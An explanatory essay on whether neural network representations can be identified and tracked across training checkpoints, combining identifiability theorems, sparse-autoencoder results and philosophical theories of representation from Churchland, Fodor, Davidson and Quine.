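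Anchors can also remove the ambiguity. Identifying corner A leaves two labellings, and identifying B as well leaves only one. The evidence could come from the inputs, if only one corner responds to legal text, or from the outputs, if only one corner raises the score of "court". If a few outputs can determine the labels of a square, knowing all of a network's outputs might resolve much more ambiguity.

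### What complete knowledge of the outputs would fix

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answer this for the last hidden layer. Their theorem covers models that turn a final hidden state $h(x)$ with $M$ entries, and a readout row $w_v$ for each token $v$, into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{h(x)\cdot w_v}}{\sum_u e^{h(x)\cdot w_u}}$$

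Many language models, including GPT-2, have this form. The theorem has two conditions:

1. Two models give exactly the same probability to every token after every input.
2. The tokens are diverse enough. There must be $M$ pairs of tokens for which the differences between the two readout rows, $w_v - w_u$, are linearly independent in both models. This requires at least $M + 1$ tokens, and language models usually have many more.

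The models' final hidden states then differ only by an invertible linear map $A$, which is the same for every input:

$$h'(x) = A\,h(x)$$

The proof compares the probabilities of two tokens. The denominator cancels, so

$$\log\frac{p(v \mid x)}{p(u \mid x)} = h(x)\cdot(w_v - w_u)$$

The left-hand side is the same in both models, so the right-hand side must be too. If the $M$ differences are the columns of a matrix $L$ in one model and $L'$ in the other, then $L^{\top}h(x) = L'^{\top}h'(x)$. Since $L'$ is invertible, $h'(x) = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}h(x)$, which gives the map $A$.

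For the square, complete output data would therefore identify which concept each corner represents, provided the four concepts lead to different predictions. It would not determine the shape the corners form, because $A$ can turn the square into any parallelogram as long as the readout changes to compensate. Distances and angles can therefore differ between models with identical outputs.

Roeder and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were more similar, up to a linear transformation, than the earlier layers tested. This fits the theorem but does not test it directly, since the four models do not have identical outputs.

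The theorem does not cover earlier layers. In Braun and colleagues' networks, a hidden layer can change a great deal while the outputs stay the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

### When the outputs are only nearly the same

Two checkpoints almost never have exactly the same outputs, so the theorem is useful for tracking only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that they do not. They measure the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log probability over tokens, weighting each token by its probability under one of the models. However small this divergence is, the final hidden states of two models can be far from any linear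 map of each other.

In a simplified version of their construction, a network sorts images into five classes, A to E, and its hidden states lie at five evenly spaced points on a circle, in the order A, B, C, D, E. Each class's readout row points the same way as its hidden state. A second network has the same arrangement but in the order A, D, B, E, C. If the hidden states have length 1 and the readout rows have length 18, both networks give the correct class a probability of more than 99.999%. The two networks' outputs are therefore almost identical, yet the best linear map from one network's hidden states to the other's explains none of the variation.

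The networks differ in which wrong classes they give the most probability. On an image of class A, the first network gives slightly more probability to B and E than to C and D, and the second does the opposite. The proof of the identifiability theorem uses these tiny probabilities as much as the large ones, but KL divergence gives them almost no weight.

In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, lengthening the readout rows from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the hidden states never rose above 0.001.

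They found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with two-dimensional final hidden states. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one training run, and between cars and horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is evidence that similar performance does not imply similar representations, but the models' outputs were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. A two-dimensional layer also forces the classes into an order around a circle, which a wider layer would not.

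Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between outputs, which compares log probabilities even for unlikely classes. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, their measure of dissimilarity between representations, which is 0 for equivalent ones, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. Unrelated representations score about 1, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. This threshold is 0.00065 for a model with 768 dimensions. It is 0.25 for the image classifiers, which have only two dimensions, but the distance between their outputs was about 1.55.

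In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were more similar to one another, both in their outputs (measured by the stricter distance) and in their representations. Similar outputs may therefore go with similar representations more often in practice than the theory guarantees. Even so, a small KL divergence between two checkpoints' outputs does not show that the last layer's geometry has stayed the same.

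### Interventions with unrestricted maps

Interventions can also provide behavioural evidence, and they show more than ordinary outputs do. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They look for a map from the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables, then replace a variable's value, in both the network and the algorithm, with its value on another input. If the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network represents the variable. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

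Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is trivial if the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer retains all the information about the input, so that no two inputs have the same hidden state.
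3. Every layer has some hidden state that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. Because each hidden state identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input, then output a hidden state that makes the network produce the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

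Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models, using the earlier task about John and Mary. The algorithm's one variable records whether the names come in the order "John and Mary … John" or "John and Mary … Mary". A complex nonlinear map achieved nearly perfect accuracy at every checkpoint of Pythia-410M, including the one with random weights, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Less complex nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

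When the variable appears therefore depends on which maps the researcher allows. With the complex map, it would appear at step 0, before the network had learned anything, and with a linear map, some time after step 3,000. The later date is much more plausible, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

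Testing on new data removes some of these false successes. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. It is reasonable to require any map between checkpoints to pass such a test, but the theorem does not determine how widely a map has to generalise before it counts as evidence about the network.

### Which ambiguities behaviour can remove

The table separates what output data can determine from what requires other evidence or assumptions.

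| Uncertainty | Would more output data settle it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several symmetrically placed features is which | Yes, if they affect the outputs differently | Shared inputs, or an irregularly placed feature |
| A nonlinear rearrangement of the last hidden layer | Only with very precise probabilities, even for unlikely tokens | Activations on shared inputs |
| An invertible linear map of the last hidden layer | No | Activations on shared inputs |
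| Which directions in a layer are its features | No | An assumption, such as sparsity |
| Whether a variable exists at all, if any map is allowed | No, even with interventions | A restriction to linear or simple maps |

Activations on shared inputs help with the second and third rows because a researcher with access to both networks' internals can fit a map between their activation spaces. Within a single run, the weights also change gradually, which makes a sudden rearrangement unlikely. Neither kind of evidence shows which directions are features, though, because the fitted map matches all directions in the two spaces, including those that don't correspond to any feature.

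Sparsity can pick out particular directions. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features that are never active together, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). All the activations then lie on the two axes. A dictionary with any other pair of directions would need both features to reconstruct most activations, so the sparsest dictionary recovers the true directions. If both features were always active, with strengths drawn independently from the same bell curve, the activations would form a round cloud, and every pair of perpendicular directions would describe it equally well.

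Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, state a general version of this idea. They assume that two networks combine the same sparse features in different ways, and that no sparse combination of features comes close to cancelling out. If a method recovers the sparse features exactly, it finds the same ones in both networks, apart from their order and signs. Comparing firing patterns on shared inputs can then determine the order. The second assumption guarantees that the features' strengths can be recovered when their directions are known, but an SAE has to learn the directions too, so exact recovery is a demanding assumption.

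Longon and colleagues also show how superposition can hide a match. A neuron that responds equally to three uncorrelated features has a correlation of only 0.58 with a neuron that responds to just one of them, even if both networks contain all three. In small networks with 64 known features and 32 neurons, comparing SAE features instead of neurons brought the matching score close to 1. With only eight neurons, the score fell, perhaps because the two networks had learned different features. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found a similar benefit in trained models, especially between models trained on different kinds of data. Each input's nearest neighbours usually overlapped more between the two models when the comparison used sparse features instead of the original activations.

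These results make sparsity a useful assumption, but sparsity does not always determine a single set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues' reproducible subspaces, for example, contain features that change with the dictionary's seed.

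## Whether a representation can be individuated without behaviour

On several theories of representation, what an internal state represents depends on what the system does with it. On these theories, two features at different checkpoints might represent different things even if they match perfectly in direction, firing pattern and geometry, because none of these comparisons measure what the network does with the features.

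Philosophers call the physical state that carries a representation its vehicle, and what it represents its content. The words "dog" and "chien" are two vehicles with the same content. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes the vehicle in a language model to be a pattern of activations, the set of vectors that a component produces over all the inputs of a task. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both vehicle and content, so "the legal-terms feature" can mean a direction in activation space or the legal terms it represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation anyway* recommends distinguishing the two, because what a model represents is a different question from which part of the model represents it.

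To individuate a representation is to say what makes it that representation and not another. The argument that this requires behaviour has three premises:

1. A representation is the one it is because of its content.
2. Its content depends on how the system uses it.
3. Only behaviour fixes how the system uses it.

If all three are true, a researcher who ignores behaviour can match vehicles but not representations.

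### Telling vehicles apart by structure

One objection is that a researcher can find out when a direction formed just by matching vehicles across checkpoints. The researcher can describe a vehicle's structure without knowing its content, just as someone who can't read Greek can still find every copy of a word in a Greek text.

Recognising a word by its shape works only if the reader knows which differences in shape matter. "Cat" looks more like "cot" than like "CAT", but it is the same word as "CAT". Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, argues that neuroscientists don't know which differences matter in the brain. Some philosophers treat the content of neural representations as partly a matter of interpretation but regard the vehicles that carry it as real, because researchers find the same patterns at other times, in other brains and with other tools. Mace replies that nobody has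 a principled measure of when two patterns are the same. If the vehicle is a group of neurons, the relevant property might be which neurons fire, how they connect to one another or where they send their signals. If it is a single neuron's activity, the relevant property might be the individual spikes, their sequence or their average rate.

In practice, neuroscientists describe patterns coarsely enough that they match, for example by averaging over a group of animals or smoothing a sequence of spikes. They also rely on function, counting two similar patterns in similar places as the same if they respond to the same stimulus and contribute to the same behaviour. Mace accepts this as good scientific practice but denies that it shows the vehicles to be real. A coarse description may lump different vehicles together or omit detail that the brain uses.

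In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace divides the difficulty into two problems. Vehicle indefinity is not knowing where a vehicle's boundaries lie, for instance whether adding a few neurons to a group describes the same vehicle better or describes a different vehicle. Vehicle disjunctivism is not knowing which of several candidates is the vehicle. For memories, the candidates include molecules, synapses and groups of neurons.

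Both problems have counterparts in artificial networks. A feature's vehicle might be its decoder direction alone, or it might include the encoder weights that determine when it fires. In the SAE that Yang followed, the directions stayed stable while the firing patterns changed, so whether its features persisted depends on this choice. The vehicles might also be neurons, directions, subspaces or attention heads, and whether the agreement mechanism in Pythia persisted depended on which of these a researcher followed.

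Mace partly blames the tools of neuroscience, which alter many things in the brain at once. Artificial networks don't have this problem, because a researcher can record every activation and change a single number. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that computing power is the only limit on such access. But complete access doesn't determine which similarities matter.

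Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, proposed a way to individuate vehicles in neural networks. Mace lists Shea's four requirements for sorting these vehicles into types. The types should capture how the network performs its task, leave out the details of particular weights and activations, apply to different networks trained on the same task, and help explain why the network succeeds on new examples. Only the second requirement makes no reference to a task or successful performance.

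The objection therefore holds in a limited form. A researcher can describe and compare vehicles without behaviour, but may need behaviour to decide which comparisons are worth making. Not every match needs its own behavioural test, because once a researcher has checked an internal rule such as Li's layer error against behaviour, the rule can replace the output test, at least within a fixed network.

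### Colour networks and the larger brain

A bolder version of the objection is that structure also determines content. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the distances between a network's activation vectors capture similarities in meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that such comparisons make sense only within one space. Two networks with different neurons have different spaces, so the theory needs a criterion for when two spaces have the same dimensions of meaning.

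Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces, so there is no need to compare the dimensions. They measured this by listing the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlating the two lists.

They tested the measure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The samples came in four numerical formats, which stood for the sensory systems of different species. Networks trained on the same format from different starting weights had correlations above 0.87 with one another. Across three of the four formats, the correlations were still above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with between three and ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another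 but only 0.23 with the input format. This suggests that the networks had not simply copied the structure of their inputs.

These results show that a comparison can ignore the number and labelling of neurons, but not that structure alone determines content. Laakso and Cottrell labelled every point with the colour sample that produced it and had trained all the networks to give the same five answers, so the networks already shared inputs and behaviour before they were compared.

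Churchland adopted the result, but Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that it concerns the wrong kind of space. It compares activation spaces, whose axes are neurons, whereas a space of meanings would have properties such as hardness or colour as its axes. Finding similar brain states in two networks is therefore not enough to show that their meanings are similar.

They also argue that a preserved structure can lose its function. Suppose a certain activation state of a group of neurons makes an animal flee. If the group were placed in a larger brain with all its internal connections intact, the same state could occur, at the same distances from the group's other states. Whether it still caused flight, or did anything at all, would depend on the neurons outside the group.

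Two networks can even share a geometry while responding to different properties of the input, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Suppose that every animal in a set of photographs is furry and every vehicle is smooth. A network that detects shape and another that detects texture could both sort the photographs into the same two clusters, with the same distances between them. Researchers could distinguish the networks with a photograph of a fur-covered truck, but only if they thought to include one. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that findings about the similarity of brains and image networks contradict each other because researchers have mistakenly inferred similar mechanisms from similar geometries.

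Many philosophers who favour structural theories think that representation requires more than structure. *Neural Representations Unobserved* sets out the standard account, which compares a structural representation to a map. The map has to resemble the terrain, and the resemblance has to guide the user's actions, even when the terrain is far away. The user must also be able to discover errors in the map.

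### Content from information about inputs

Informational theories hold that a representation's content comes from the information it carries rather than from how it is used. If a feature fires on legal text and nothing else, it carries information about legal text whatever the later layers do with it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes probing results as evidence that language models meet the criteria of these theories.

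Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe three ways to measure this relation. Let $r$ be a neural response, $s$ the property it may represent and $n$ some other property of the input. The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about a variable, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The measures are

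$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid s)}{H(r \mid s)}$$

Sensitivity is high if one can infer the property $s$ from the response, and specificity is high if $s$ explains most changes in the response. Invariance is high if another property makes no further difference to the response once $s$ is known.

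Take the feature from earlier that first detects definitions only in English and later also in Japanese. Suppose that half of the passages are definitions, half of each kind are in English, and the feature misses a tenth of the definitions that it should detect. The measures are then:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to definitions | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Specificity to definitions | 0.35 | 0.76 |
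| Invariance to language | 0.24 | 1 |

A correlation between the two firing patterns would show that the feature had changed, but these measures also show how it changed. They need labelled inputs and activations but not the network's outputs, so a researcher can apply them to every checkpoint without a behavioural anchor.

But information is too common to fix content by itself. A layer cannot contain information about the input that earlier layers lacked, so the first layer of a language model carries at least as much information about grammatical number as the last. Pohl and colleagues give the example of the brain's visual system, where sophisticated models can already decode an object's category from early areas. Later areas carry no more information about the category, but they respond to it more specifically.

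The measures also depend on which properties a researcher includes. If every red apple in an experiment is ripe and every green one unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Adding some ripe green apples would expose the mistake.

Error presents a deeper problem. Suppose a state usually occurs when an animal sees a dog but also occurs when it sees a horse in poor light. We want to call the second case a mistake. But the state carries information about "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and if that is its content, there was no mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents this puzzle, Fodor's disjunction problem, as one that any theory of representation must solve. One solution is to look at how the state is used. If later processing treats it as a sign of a dog, for example by preparing the animal to hear barking, that is a reason to call the response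 to the horse an error.

Some theories hold that what a feature represents depends on its history as well as its use. In Shea's later theory, as Harding describes it, information counts as content if it helps to explain how a system performs a task that learning or selection has stabilised. On this theory, the features of a network with random weights represent nothing, even if they respond selectively to a single word, because the network has not yet learned a task. Checkpoints from the same run share much of their history, so this requirement matters less for comparing features later in training.

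### Use inside the network

Even if a representation's content depends on how it is used, that use might not have to affect the output. Pohl and colleagues call a response functional if other processes in the brain use the information it carries. In their example, a person decides whether to eat an apple. Activity that carries information about its ripeness may spill over into an area that plays no part in the decision, and the spillover isn't functional. Researchers have to intervene on the activity to tell whether it is functional.

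The intervention can be behavioural but doesn't have to be. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating one area of a monkey's brain increased the information about visual stimuli in another area. Cunningham and colleagues did the equivalent in a language model. So researchers can get evidence of use without looking at outputs, and the premise that only behaviour determines use is too strong.

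Its defenders can answer that a feature's causal effects count as use of its information only if they depend on which property the feature carries information about. Most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to the next component, so adding almost any vector to the activation slightly shrinks everything else in it, whatever the vector represents. A feature that only causes this shrinkage still has effects throughout the network, but no later layer uses what the feature represents.

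A second difficulty is that the internal causes and effects depend on how a researcher divides the system into parts. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that takes four binary digits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs whether the two answers agree. In an equivalent description, the internal variables are whether the first two digits are equal and whether the two answers agree, so the second variable already contains the output.

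Suppose the digits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and a researcher intervenes to change the first answer:

| | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Output: do the answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Yes | No | No |
| Change the first answer, hold the second fixed | No | No | Yes |
| Change the first answer, hold the agreement fixed | No | Yes | No |

In the original description, the circuit uses the first answer, because changing it alone changes the output. In the alternative, changing it alone has no effect, so the circuit seems not to use it. Each description translates exactly into the other, so no causal data can show that either is wrong. This is a small version of the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted maps.

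When two descriptions fit equally well, the network's structure can decide between them. Geiger and colleagues also construct a small neural network that implements the circuit. One pair of its hidden units encodes the first answer and another pair encodes the second, which is a good reason to prefer the original description. Internal causal role therefore works best as a criterion when a researcher combines it with a view about which parts of a network are natural units.

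### What behaviour adds

Behaviour also provides a standard of success, which internal effects lack. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is.

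In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can use a probe to test whether the activations carry information about parts of speech, then remove that information to test whether the model uses it. The researcher can also test for misrepresentation by correcting the encoding of "waltzes" and checking whether the classification improves. The last two tests need the model's outputs, because only the outputs can be right or wrong about the sentence.

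*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general. Tracking a single feature would then require a separate history for each task, because the feature might represent grammatical number for verb agreement at one checkpoint but not yet for choosing pronouns.

The most ambitious case for using behaviour to individuate representations comes from work on interpreting people. Donald Davidson, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), imagined an interpreter who knows neither a speaker's language nor their beliefs and can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts in which circumstances. He advised assigning meanings that make the speaker mostly right. David Lewis, in a 1974 paper with the same title, asked how all the physical facts about a person determine what they believe, desire and mean. One of his constraints is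 that the beliefs and desires should make sense of what the person does.

Lewis gives behaviour a special role, but his evidence also includes facts about the brain. Davidson and Lewis also interpret whole agents, whereas a feature accepts no sentences and has no desires. Harding limits the three criteria to parts of a system for a similar reason.

Behaviour may not settle content either. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine described a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since the two are always present together. The linguist can ask further questions, but their translation is open to the same doubt. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. Lewis later answered that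 some properties, such as being a rabbit, are more natural than others, so an interpreter should prefer them. Researchers who allow only linear maps or sparse dictionaries make a similar choice.

Quine's argument is a smaller problem for matching features than for interpreting them. Suppose two features would fire on the same inputs in any circumstances, and all later layers treat them alike. On any theory that derives content from information and use, they have the same content, whether that is about rabbits or rabbit parts. A researcher can therefore establish that two features represent the same thing without knowing exactly what it is.

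Real checkpoints never match that closely, however, so the researcher has to decide which differences to ignore. Fodor and Lepore stress that things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter which one. For example, a landscape with a tiger is very similar to one without a tiger, but the difference can be important.

### Four positions

The answers to the argument fall into four groups:

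| Position | Closest supporters | What makes two features the same |
|---|---|---|
| Structure suffices | Churchland; Laakso and Cottrell | The same relations to other states |
| Internal causal role suffices | Geiger and colleagues | The same causes and the same effects on later parts of the network |
| Behaviour is required | Davidson and Lewis (for whole agents); Harding (for a given task) | The same contribution to what the system does |
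| There is no fact beyond the purpose of the comparison | Mace | Likeness in the respects that the purpose makes relevant |

The third position has a weak and a strong version. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) say that calling brain activity a representation implies that later neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour. This is the weak version. It only sets a condition for being a representation, so a researcher could confirm that two features contribute to behaviour and then match them by other means. The argument with three premises requires the strong version, in which behaviour also determines which representation each feature is.

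Supporters of the fourth position argue for it in different ways. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan distinguishes the mathematical content of a computation, such as the function it computes, from its cognitive content, which concerns things like edges or faces. Mace counts Egan among the philosophers who take a pragmatic view of content but treat vehicles as real, and recommends pragmatism about vehicles too. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how different sciences use the word "representation", offers no single definition because the concept varies with the field and the project. This is a weaker claim, since each project might still have a correct answer.

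Research on circuits illustrates how purposes can differ. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, asks when two language models have the same circuit. A head's number within its layer is useless for this, because it depends on the network's seed. Trott suggests five kinds of correspondence:

- Functional: removing each circuit changes behaviour in a similar way.
- Developmental: the circuits appear at similar times in training.
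- Positional: they lie at similar depths.
- Relational: they have a similar internal structure and similar connections to other components.
- Configurational: their weights occupy similar positions among all possible weights.

Trott considers the functional kind the most important, but only that one requires the models' outputs.

To try out the scheme, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine network seeds each. Within each size, these heads appeared at very similar times across seeds. In larger models, they appeared earlier, developed faster and attended to the previous token more strongly. Trott identified the heads by where they attend, which is an internal property, and notes that this doesn't establish their function. It was enough to compare when the heads develop, but a researcher who planned to remove them would need to know what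 they do.

The fourth position is hard to refute, but it can make disagreement look more arbitrary than it is. Once the purpose is fixed, a match can be wrong under any convention. For example, if the purpose is to find a backdoor feature again after fine-tuning, a feature unrelated to the backdoor is the wrong match.

### Two features that always fire together

Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), and both fire at strength 1 on exactly the same legal texts. Removing the first lowers the score for "court", and removing the second lowers the score for "judge".

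Two features with orthogonal directions that always fire together, each with activation 1, count as one representation if the criterion is firing pattern or information about inputs. A sparse autoencoder would probably also merge them, because a single entry along the diagonal rebuilds their sum with a penalty of 1.41λ per token, compared with 2λ for two entries. By causal role or behaviour, they seem to be two representations. However, the network's ordinary outputs depend only on the sum of the two features, so revealing the difference requires intervening on one of them.

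The different effects still don't show that there are two representations. The sum, (1, 1), can also be split into (2, 0) and (−1, 1), or into infinitely many other pairs. The two "features" in each pair always fire together and can have different effects when removed. If different effects were enough, the layer would contain as many representations as there are ways to split a vector.

Upstream causes provide a better reason to count two representations. If one attention head writes (1, 0) and another writes (0, 1), the network itself has two processes, and a researcher can block either one. Geiger and colleagues include upstream causes in a state's causal role, so they can distinguish this case from an arbitrary division, which is impossible with a test based on outputs alone.

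### A feature that nothing reads

A feature might fire reliably on legal text even though no later component uses it. A researcher could still track it from checkpoint to checkpoint by its direction and firing pattern. It would represent legal text on an informational theory, but it would represent nothing if representation requires use.

Theories based on use and theories based on information can give different dates for when a representation began. If a later layer starts to read the feature at step 5,000, a theory based on use implies that the representation began then, although nothing changed in the feature's own layer. On a theory based on information, it began when the feature first fired on legal text. The date based on use is more informative for explaining the model's answers, but the earlier date matters more for building a monitor that reads the model's activations, because the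 monitor can use information that the model ignores.

A feature can have an internal causal role without affecting behaviour. Suppose the case is changed so that one later layer now reads the feature, but another cancels the result before it reaches the output. The network uses the information, so the feature represents legal text if internal causal role is enough for representation, but tests of the output would not detect it. It would be strange to deny that the feature represents anything just because a later layer cancels its effect. The same goes for a backdoor feature when its trigger is absent, although someone who thinks representation depends on behaviour can appeal here to what the model would do if it received the trigger.

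### One feature with a new readout

Finally, suppose that a feature in the last layer keeps its direction and fires on the same legal texts, but someone replaces the readout so that the feature raises the score of the German word "Gericht" instead of "court". The feature's structure and the information it carries are unchanged, but its effect on the output is different. Its internal causal role can't be distinguished from that effect, because only the readout reads the last layer. For a feature many layers earlier, most of the internal causal role would stay the same.

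Most people would say that the feature still represents legal text and that the model now answers in German. Replacing a thermometer's Celsius scale with a Fahrenheit one doesn't change what the mercury measures. A theory based on use can accept this too, as long as it describes use by what the output is about rather than by which token it is. "Court" and "Gericht" are both appropriate continuations of a legal text.

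The verdict is less clear if the new readout raises the score of "water" instead, so that the model makes bad predictions on legal text. The feature may still represent legal text while the readout misuses it. Or the feature may now represent water and be wrong on every legal text, since the only component that reads it uses it to predict water. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that a representation's function depends partly on the systems that use it, which gives the second description some support.

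The feature's training history makes the first description more plausible at the moment of the swap. The weights that produce the feature developed because it helped to predict legal text, and they have not yet changed. If training continued with the new readout, it would probably adjust the feature, the readout or both until the predictions improved, and the feature might come to represent water. A theory that takes history into account can describe this as a gradual change in content.
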